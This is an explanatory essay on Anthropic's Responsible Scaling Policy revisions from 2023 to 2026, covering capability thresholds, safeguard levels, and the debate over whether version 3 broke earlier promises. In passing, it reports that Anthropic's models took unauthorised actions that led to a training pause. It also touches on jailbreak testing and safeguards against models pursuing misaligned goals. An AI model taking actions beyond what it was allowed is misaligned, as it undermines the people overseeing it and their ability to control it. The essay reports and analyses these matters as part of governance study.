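# What Safety Critics Infer from Anthropic's Revisions of Its Responsible Scaling Policy

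## The policy and its revisions since 2023

Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place that would keep the risk at an acceptable level. "Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power. No law required the policy, and Anthropic can change it. By July 2026 the company had issued nine versions.

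Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as both an internal procedure for managing risk and a prototype that other companies might adopt and regulators might learn from. Its design follows a framework from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts company frameworks of this kind among the foundations of California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This influence on legislation is one reason people with no stake in Anthropic read amendments to the policy closely.

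### From a bioweapons test to a set of safeguards

Versions 1.0 to 2.2 rested on if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that Anthropic had named in advance, the company had to have a set of safeguards in place before it went on. Version 3 moved away from much of this structure, but most of the arguments about the revisions refer back to it, so this section follows one model through the rules in version 2.2.

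Suppose that Anthropic's existing models all ran under the baseline safeguards. To find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company began with a preliminary assessment. The model counted as notably more capable, and needed a comprehensive assessment, if automated tests showed at least a fourfold gain in "effective compute" or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated since the last full round of testing. A model that met neither condition needed no more testing. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as raw computation, so a fourfold gain means that the new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training computation.

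In the comprehensive assessment, staff had to identify the most likely routes to harm, including who the attackers might be, how they would proceed, and at which steps a lack of skill would stop them. They then had to test whether the model supplied the missing skill. They tested a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because a real attacker might steal the model or get around its refusals (a "jailbreak"). They also had to consider what the model could do with the fine-tuning, tools and expert prompting that such an attacker could realistically obtain. Finally, they had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

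If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply stronger safeguards, even without proof that the model could help build a weapon. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made this decision based on a written Capability Report. If they chose to deploy the model, they had to share the decision beforehand with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with some independence from investors that elects part of the board.

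For our imagined model, the threshold was CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which concerns help for people with only basic technical training. If the model crossed it, or Anthropic could not rule that out, the company had to meet a higher standard for both deploying the model and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had to document these safeguards in another report and test the model again to confirm that the model did not need the next level of safeguards. If the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on the dangerous subject. If it could not do that either, it had to restrict deployment and further training.

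Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model met the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, which was enough under the policy's burden-of-proof rule.

### Levels, thresholds and standards

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered tier of safeguards, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. In version 1.0 the term also referred to models, so older discussions mention "an ASL-3 model". Since version 2.0 it has referred only to safeguards. ASL-2, the baseline of our worked case, required both ordinary measures against misuse, such as harmlessness training and automated detection, and security that would probably stop most opportunistic thieves.

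Version 2.2 contained four thresholds that could trigger a move up.

| Threshold | What a model could do | What Anthropic then had to have |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | The ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams | By Anthropic's expectation, the ASL-4 versions of both standards, with details to follow |
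| AI R&D-4 | Do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely | The ASL-3 Security Standard, and a written case that the company had found and mitigated the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling, that is, of growth in effective compute | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and probably another written case |

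The threshold numbers did not always match the ASL numbers. CBRN-3 led to ASL-3 safeguards, but AI R&D-4 also required ASL-3 security. AI R&D-4 did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, because the concern was less about what customers might do with the model than about what the model might do inside the company. Anthropic could treat both AI R&D thresholds as out of reach as long as a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It set no threshold for large cyberattacks but listed them as a capability to keep under study.

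The ASL-3 Deployment Standard required Anthropic to show that its protections against misuse would withstand persistent attempts to get the model's help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic needed several layers of defence, simulated attacks by its own testers, monitoring, and fixes quick enough that no jailbreak would stay useful for long.

The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal its model weights: criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and broad state programmes that do not specifically target Anthropic. The company expected this work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its staff. The standard did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or, from version 2.2, "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees with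 access to the systems that process the weights.

Anthropic never wrote out ASL-4 in full in these versions, beyond the remark that its security part would protect against theft by states. Critics therefore often reach for a scale from outside. RAND, an American research institute, published a report in 2024 on securing model weights that ranks defences from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker they could probably stop:

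- SL4 is security that can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence services of major states.
- SL5 is security that can likely thwart most of the operations to which the most capable of those institutions give top priority.

RAND's security levels and Anthropic's are separate scales, so ASL-4 does not by definition mean SL4. The comparison is still useful for ASL-3, which falls below SL4 because it does not cover attacks by states that deliberately target Anthropic.

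Version 3 renamed the thresholds again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces CBRN-3 with a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, which keeps much of the old wording, and CBRN-4 with one for "novel" weapons. The novel-weapons threshold now concerns a well-resourced team that could use a model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Another entry covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. For both novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with" SL4, but does not itself promise to do so.

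Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold that succeeded AI R&D-5. It will treat this threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, so that further acceleration looks likely. Doubling means making two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. In a doubled year, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9).

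*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a 10 November 2026 amendment to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus in which the company stated that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based that determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

### Nine versions

The dates below are those on which each version took effect.

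| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Introduces capability thresholds and required safeguards; replaces fixed tests with a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold; moves the regular testing interval from three months to six; adds an AI R&D threshold |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds CBRN-4; splits the AI R&D threshold in two; records that Anthropic will reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards instead of defining the next level's evaluations in advance |
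| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite; separates the company's own plans from recommendations to the industry; introduces Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the automated R&D threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
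| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the LTBT request external review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the LTBT |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; adjusts when Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of a single model |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the automated R&D threshold again; lets Risk Reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication; requires disclosure of redactions; guarantees the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

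Anthropic now revises the policy more often. Thirteen months passed between the first version and the second, while four revisions followed version 3.0 within five months. The number of versions is a poor measure of change, though. Version 2.2 altered one footnote, a change people still argue about, while version 3.0 replaced the whole text. The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, also changes without a new version number. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records goals that the company completed, postponed or retired as late as October 2026, three months after version 3.4.

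Anthropic records changes to the policy in a changelog at the end of the document and on a web page (Anthropic, 2026) that keeps the old versions, with a dated note on most updates. As of 1 July 2026, that page offered a redline, a copy with every alteration marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It listed none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two largest rewrites, so readers have to compare the texts themselves to see exactly what those versions removed.

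The two records do not always match, either. Anthropic announced its new commitment to reconsider the thresholds in the web note on version 2.1, but mentioned giving up an older commitment only in the changelog. It wrote on the web page about version 3.1 that neither of the two updates significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the changelog it wrote nearly the same sentence, but then acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the automated R&D threshold. These discrepancies are small, but they mean that readers cannot rely on Anthropic's own label for a revision, "minor" or "clarifying", to determine how much it changed.

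### Who the critics are

The people who have argued hardest over these revisions think that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. They include researchers, campaigners and staff at organisations that evaluate models, and many of them write on the field's forums and newsletters. Many partly trusted Anthropic and had hoped that the policy would restrain it, so they are disappointed in a way that an outright opponent of the company would not be.

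Some critics read each revision of the policy in light of Anthropic's longer record. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls the company frustrating. He credits it with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though in his view that culture is still inadequate. He also discusses an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode. Calvin had listed things that made him ask what sort of company Anthropic was, including version 3 of the policy, enormous purchases of computing power, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Amodei answered with his own list, which included the company's support for SB 53 and its delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps required substantial sacrifices.

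Evaluators can see material that the public cannot. METR, whose framework inspired the policy, now reviews parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published version. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July 2026 was low. But it disputed the reading of Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Commentators who sort everybody into defenders and opponents miss this mixed position.

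In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in his own name, said he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He maintained that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but granted that readers could easily have thought the company was irrevocably binding itself.

The texts and dates are public, and the critics mostly agree on them. They disagree about which changes are evidence about Anthropic, and what those changes show. A revision is evidence about a company only if one sort of company would be more likely to make it than another. A company learning from experience would rewrite a definition that worked badly, but so would a company that had begun to find the definition inconvenient, so the rewriting alone is weak evidence of either. The timing may be better evidence, as may the reasons Anthropic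 gave at the time and whether a safeguard was strengthened or weakened when it was about to apply. Even then, the evidence could bear on Anthropic's sincerity or only on its skill at drafting rules for a technology it did not yet understand. It could also reveal little about Anthropic in particular, if any developer facing the same competition would have made the same changes.

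## The case that the revisions are prudent refinement

The fullest defence of the revisions comes from Karnofsky, who led the largest of them. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted one. He joined full-time in January 2025 and a month later started pushing for what became version 3. He published his defence in a post on 24 February 2026, the day that version took effect. Few people know better what the old policy did inside Anthropic. But he is also defending his own work, and a reader who replied to the post pointed out that he stands to gain, through his marriage, from the company's success.

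His argument has several premises, and a critic can accept some and reject others. The policy was meant to make companies build safeguards and to prepare the way for regulation, not to make one company stop. It worked when its targets were achievable but did damage when they weren't, and the next targets were far out of reach. Pausing alone to meet them would not have made the world safer, and no government was about to make everyone pause. He concludes that Anthropic did better to change the policy early than to wait until it was about to break it.

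### What the policy was for

Karnofsky lists three goals from 2023. The first was a forcing function, a public target that makes a company do safety work it would otherwise put off. A company that has declared certain safeguards necessary for a certain kind of model will be embarrassed to have the model without them, so it will try hard to get them ready. The second goal was a testbed for regulation. Legislators find it easier to require a safeguard that several developers already use, or have at least publicly called important. The third was shared knowledge of the risks, with more testing for dangerous abilities and a clearer link between each test and a particular way things could go wrong.

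A company could serve all three goals without ever stopping work, and Karnofsky maintains that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He did not rule out a pause, since a few developers far ahead of everyone else might have slowed down somewhat. But METR's first post on these policies already suggested an escape clause. If a developer found the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had tried all other remedies, it could in some circumstances keep scaling, as long as it told its employees, its board and the authorities that scaling was no longer safe.

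This is good evidence about Karnofsky's own intentions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic of Anthropic, grants that Karnofsky had described the policy as a weaker commitment than many of his colleagues did. The evidence about the company's intentions is poorer, because Karnofsky did not work there when it wrote the first version. Whether the old text amounted to a promise depends on its wording and on what other employees said about it.

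### What the old policy did inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's best example of a forcing function is the company's defence against jailbreaks. Researchers at Anthropic built classifiers, which screen what users ask and what Claude answers, largely because of pressure from the policy. Much of the work came afterwards, when engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, rule on exemption requests, and make sure that partners who offer Claude on their own platforms ran the same protections. These teams had different managers and priorities, and many of their members had their own opinions about what was dangerous. A published standard with the leadership's support gave them a common goal.

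Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on how it met the ASL-3 standard. When someone later proposed relaxing a protection, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects deserved so much effort, but he believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy. Outsiders cannot check this. The claim is credible partly because it does not entirely suit his argument, since his best example comes from the old policy, which required Anthropic to hold back a model if safeguards were missing. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic will invest too little in precautions if it no longer expects to have to stop without them. Karnofsky thinks the threat of a halt mattered little. In his view, most of the pressure came from everyone knowing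 that the leadership had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. A missed target would still embarrass the company and count against people in performance reviews. Because the public goal and the threat were both present, we cannot tell from this one success which mattered more.

Karnofsky calls the effect on information security mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work, which he thinks was good, and concentrated on protecting model weights. To protect them, it introduced egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the company's systems and so slow the copying of anything as large as a model. He considers the controls a reasonable bet, but he worries that the emphasis on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3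 security had to stop a technically skilled insider.

Karnofsky's argument depends most on the preparations for ASL-4 and ASL-5. People generally took the old policy to require Anthropic to protect model weights against state-backed attackers once a model reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5. In February 2026, Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

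Karnofsky reports that the urgency that had driven ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down alone, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think that the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted the pressure removed.

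In making this argument, Karnofsky, who advised on the policy, also admits that commercial consequences were influencing safety judgments, as sceptics of self-regulation would expect. Anthropic removed those consequences, but it could instead have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky wants regular external review but thought it too untested to require straight away. Suitable reviewers are scarce, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and may become donors to its non-profits. If a reviewer judged Anthropic unfairly, the company would also struggle to respond in public, because the evidence would be secret.

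Later events partly fit his diagnosis. In November 2026 Anthropic could more easily declare that it had met the successor to AI R&D-5 because the finding no longer obliged it to stop, but for the same reason the finding now restrains it less.

To show that the higher requirements were out of reach, Anthropic cites RAND's statement that SL5 security is "currently not possible". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because SL5 is RAND's top level, whereas the next safeguards due were those of ASL-4, and for the corresponding thresholds version 3.4 recommends only something close to SL4. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's judgement about whether it could have reached that level in two years. Anthropic's better point is that it gave up the requirement openly. Since it had never defined ASL-4 in full, it could instead have written a definition that was easy to meet and claimed to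 have kept to the policy.

### Targets that a company can reach

Karnofsky concludes that a target works as a forcing function when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A target is robustly beneficial if the company is unlikely to find later that the same effort would have reduced more risk elsewhere. The jailbreak target was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. The ASL-3 security target, if read as requiring Anthropic to stop skilled insiders, was ambitious but unrealistic in the time available. On the weaker reading, it was not ambitious enough, since Anthropic could probably have met it even without the bandwidth controls. The targets for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were nowhere near achievable.

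The old policy started from the question of what it would take to make the risk low. Karnofsky had supported that approach in 2023, partly because he assumed companies would object to anything they could not do. For the new Roadmap, he and his colleagues asked the people who would have to do the work whether they thought it was feasible. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries for a personal record than when he tries for a world record.

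He also wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and says this is not because he values business goals for their own sake. He argues that if a safeguard is burdensome and achieves little, the people who implement it may satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. It also takes up the time of the employees who care most about safety, and may turn the rest of the industry against safety work. A rigid commitment is meant to make it harder to do the wrong thing, but if its drafters misjudged the future, it makes it harder to do the right thing, so a company should make fewer such commitments the less confident it is in its foresight.

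The obvious weakness is that the company decides what counts as achievable, as one goal on the Roadmap shows. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of doing this by 1 January 2027. It reports completing the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September.

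A defender can say that Anthropic solved a research problem almost three months early and measured itself against outsiders, though a sceptic can reply that it chose the goal and the measure and then judged the result itself. One goal is not enough evidence to settle the disagreement. Finishing every goal early would suggest that the company was setting them too low, and the consequences of missing a goal will become clear only when it misses one.

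Karnofsky concedes that nothing in version 3 forces a company to set good goals. He relies on committed staff and on outsiders who compare what companies publish. Mowshowitz agrees that aspirations make action more likely, but thinks they bind a company only weakly once it has decided not to act. He also points out that Karnofsky treats anger over broken commitments as a reason to make fewer commitments, even though that anger was the only way to enforce them.

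A company that follows the rule can meet every achievable target while the danger from its models remains unacceptable. Karnofsky accepts this, and says he never believed voluntary policies could make the risk very low. He therefore has to explain why such a company should carry on.

### Why not pause alone?

Anthropic argues in version 3.0, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise told *TIME* that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid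 slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

Critics often see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by carrying on whatever the others do. On this view, a company that announces it will carry on makes an agreement less likely. Karnofsky thinks this description does not fit. He says some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, so he does not think better coordination between companies would solve the problem.

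Karnofsky uses what he calls the "grey zone" to answer the argument that a lone pause might still do good by alarming governments. A company is in this zone when it cannot show that a model is safe but also cannot convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic has been in this position with biological weapons since May 2025. It explains that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused on evidence like this would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader of a race can most credibly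 propose a draw, so a company that has fallen behind has less influence over the others.

He would favour a unilateral pause in some circumstances. He has written these down privately, so outsiders cannot evaluate them. He doubts that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule in advance, because so much depends on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing.

Anthropic has kept to this position, stating in June 2026 that a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports. According to Quartz (2026), a credible slowdown would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Verification is difficult because a training run is far easier to conceal than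 a missile silo.

Some people outside the company agree. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wrote that voluntary slowdowns had been a good idea in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that such an agreement was no longer plausible. He also called racing the right choice in 2026, both for profit and for the sake of most people now alive. Mowshowitz also quotes Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, who endorsed only the point about slowdowns and said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now. Karnofsky says the revision was mainly about design flaws, and that he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. The two accounts are compatible, but an improvement in politics would give Anthropic reason to restore its commitments only if it had misread politics, and not if it thinks the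 design was wrong.

One reader of Karnofsky's post objected that a developer's caution depends on what it does, so a developer that moves as fast as it can to keep pace with an incautious rival is no longer cautious. Karnofsky can reply that Anthropic may match a rival's speed and still have better safeguards. Kaplan's statement shows the limits of that reply, since he said Anthropic would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz answers that a model is no less dangerous when other companies have dangerous models too.

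The argument is also strongest for a company that is behind its rivals. If a rival already has an equally dangerous model, a second one may add little risk. The exit clause in version 2.2 reflected this by applying only when another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that under version 3, Anthropic is prepared to cross a threshold first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that a company in the lead can influence others to adopt better practices but also speeds up the whole field.

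The same essay contains some evidence that rivals do sometimes follow. Amodei writes that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, unilateral steps can spread, but expensive ones presumably spread less easily, and a long pause is about the most expensive step there is.

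Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. Anthropic has since slowed down twice. In the summer of 2026, it paused some training for several weeks after its models had taken unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In November, it held back the general release of new advanced models and delayed the training of its next one by six weeks (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Karnofsky's prediction arguably still holds, because a few weeks is much less than the years he thought ASL-4 might take, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the November delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

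These episodes do offer some evidence about how much a company loses by slowing down alone. Amodei called the delays costly, but Nolan (2026) found in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the November news. The share price reflects what investors expect from a short delay, so it can't show how a long one would affect the company's position. But the rise is evidence against assuming that investors will punish every unilateral slowdown.

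### Whether political will is a given

Anthropic said it wrote version 3 partly because governments had been slow to act. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Instead, Anthropic wrote, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had gained little traction at the US federal level.

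I.M.J. McInnis, in a reply to Karnofsky that Mowshowitz reproduces, objects that companies like Anthropic help shape the political will whose absence they regret. He complains that Amodei opens many of his essays by dismissing a pause. McInnis argues that if competition is forcing Anthropic to give up things that are good for human survival, the company should say so as loudly as it can and tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's leaders rarely described the situation with proper urgency in the years before they cited it as a reason to change course.

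Karnofsky gives this objection some support when he observes that legislators are much more willing to require what companies already do than what nobody does. Mowshowitz replies that this is a reason to keep commitments, because each one that a company drops leaves legislators with less to copy. Karnofsky answers that the new policy makes clear to regulators that companies will not keep the risk low on their own, so governments cannot leave the matter to them. Another reader doubted Karnofsky's claim that no regulation had come close to demanding a pause, and cited the European Union's Code of Practice, under which developers may proceed only if they judge the systemic risk acceptable. But developers make that judgement themselves, so the Code does not go as far as a fixed rule for when to stop.

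Anthropic has since moved partway towards what McInnis wanted. In June 2026 it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. By November Amodei was proposing legislation to limit the pace of AI, although he still called a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The company could evidently have said more, and sooner. It is harder to tell whether that would have changed the politics. Scripps News links the rise in public concern during 2026 to an incident involving OpenAI's models, and such an event may influence governments more than any essay.

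### Why the change came in February 2026

Anthropic could have left the old policy in place until it needed the exit clause. Karnofsky does not think this would have been obviously wrong, but he gives several reasons against it. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for what they could achieve and another for what would make the risk low, and would not have known which to follow. He also doubts that invoking the clause would have caused productive public alarm. He expects that in the grey zone, Anthropic would have announced that it was lowering its safeguards, nobody would have acted, and other developers would have learned that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

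He wanted the change even earlier. He says the old requirements were distorting work on safeguards every day, and the new Risk Reports and Roadmaps needed time to mature before other companies might adopt them. He also thought that the last possible moment for a revision might arrive soon, and that waiting until then would have looked much worse than revising on principle. Kaplan likewise denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

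Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, is a less comfortable defender. He considers version 3 a substantial improvement but felt something like grief for the spirit of version 1.0. He also admits that Anthropic and many of its staff, including him, made the early commitments sound more ironclad than they were, which he calls poor judgement.

The critics concede a good deal about the timing of the revisions. Mowshowitz thinks it is better to abandon a commitment openly and in advance than to break it quietly later. Habryka goes further and calls the old policy unworkable, given what Anthropic is trying to do. He thinks the company was right to abandon it, but would still hold it accountable for having made the promises.

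## The case that the revisions broke promises

Habryka can hold both views because whether Anthropic should have kept the old policy is a separate question from whether it owes anything for giving it up. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction in his article of 1 April 2026. The commenter aysja, replying to Karnofsky on the forum LessWrong, is less forgiving and thinks the new policy is also less safe. Between them, the three critics claim that Anthropic presented the policy as binding, that other people acted on that, that the company changed the policy when keeping it became burdensome, and that it kept the benefits it had gained from the promise.

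Anthropic's staff have conceded much of the first claim. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself not to back out of its commitments, and Habryka counts more than a dozen occasions on which employees told him that it had. But the policy always allowed for revision, as Habryka admits, which makes it harder for the critics to argue that revising it broke a promise.

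Habryka answers, in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, with an analogy about a website. A user asks how likely the site is to share private messages with outsiders. The owner replies, somewhat scornfully, that the privacy policy clearly commits the site never to do this. A week later the owner uses a clause that allows changes to the policy, shares the messages, and explains that the earlier answer only described the policy as it was at the time. Most people would say that the owner had broken a promise, because the user wanted to know what would happen to the messages.

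The comparison is too harsh in one respect. Anthropic announced its change before declaring that any model had crossed the relevant thresholds, so it is more like an owner who warns users before sending anything. But a warning helps only people who can still change what they did. Users can't take back messages they have already written, and someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of the policy can't get that time back. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether anyone relied on the policy in ways they can't undo.

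### Who relied on the promise

aysja claims that many people relied on the promise and based career decisions on it. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but he was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who made important plans as a result. He had mostly come across a single quotation, from a colleague who disputes the critics' reading of it.

Habryka recalls often talking with people who thought it vital to beat China to powerful AI. He would object that China would simply steal the model weights, and they would answer that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to withstanding such thefts. He thinks that without the policy and the publicity around it, more people would have known that this level of security was out of reach, and some would have chosen a different strategy.

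His other example is the career choices of people in AI safety. He believes the decision to pursue if-then commitments, instead of pressing governments directly to slow AI down, influenced those choices more than any other decision did. Many people joined organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which could develop tests for whether the "if" condition had been met. One commenter in the thread objected that the emphasis on testing was older than if-then commitments and that testing has other uses. The people who joined these organisations were also relying only partly on Anthropic's word, and partly on a general idea about policy.

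The evidence that Anthropic benefited is better, because some of it comes from inside the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argued to Drake Thomas that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to hard regulation. He also thought it plausible that the commitments had helped attract investors, but could not confirm it. Thomas expected that staff had sometimes used the commitments to dismiss critics, though he thought the example usually given was a poor one. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but not that it had held back regulation, because its aim had been to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. He declined to comment on fundraising.

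Habryka says more bluntly that the policy gave senior employees a social licence to work at Anthropic, and that they are now worth at least $10 million each. But their wealth comes from the company's success, and it is hard to say how much of that success came from the policy. None of these examples includes a specific person who took a job or invested because of the policy, so the critics have shown more clearly that the promise helped Anthropic than that it harmed anyone in particular.

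### Why removing the if-then structure is different

Karnofsky describes the original policy as a first version that he always expected to revise. aysja calls it misleading to present the move away from unilateral pausing as a natural extension of a living document, and Mowshowitz agrees. aysja thinks people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but that few would have predicted it would drop the if-then structure, which many saw as the main reason to think the policy would make anyone safer.

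Under the earlier rule, if Anthropic had learned that a planned protection did little against state-backed thieves, it could have replaced it with another. But once a model crossed the CBRN-4 threshold for weapons development, the company would still have had to put adequate protections in place or stop. If the protections were too weak, critics could have argued that Anthropic was not meeting the rule. Under version 3, Anthropic can conclude that a model is highly dangerous, lack the safeguards it recommends to the industry, and go ahead, as long as it documents its reasoning in a Risk Report.

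Karnofsky replied that other major projects of his had become almost unrecognisable from the original pitch, and that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. He said he would never have agreed that only the details would change. Another participant answered that a project can end up very different from its first design without violating any safety commitment. Karnofsky's reply is good evidence that he did not personally mislead anyone. It does not settle what Anthropic owed to people who had heard something firmer from his colleagues, because the content of a promise depends partly on what the speaker led the listener to expect.

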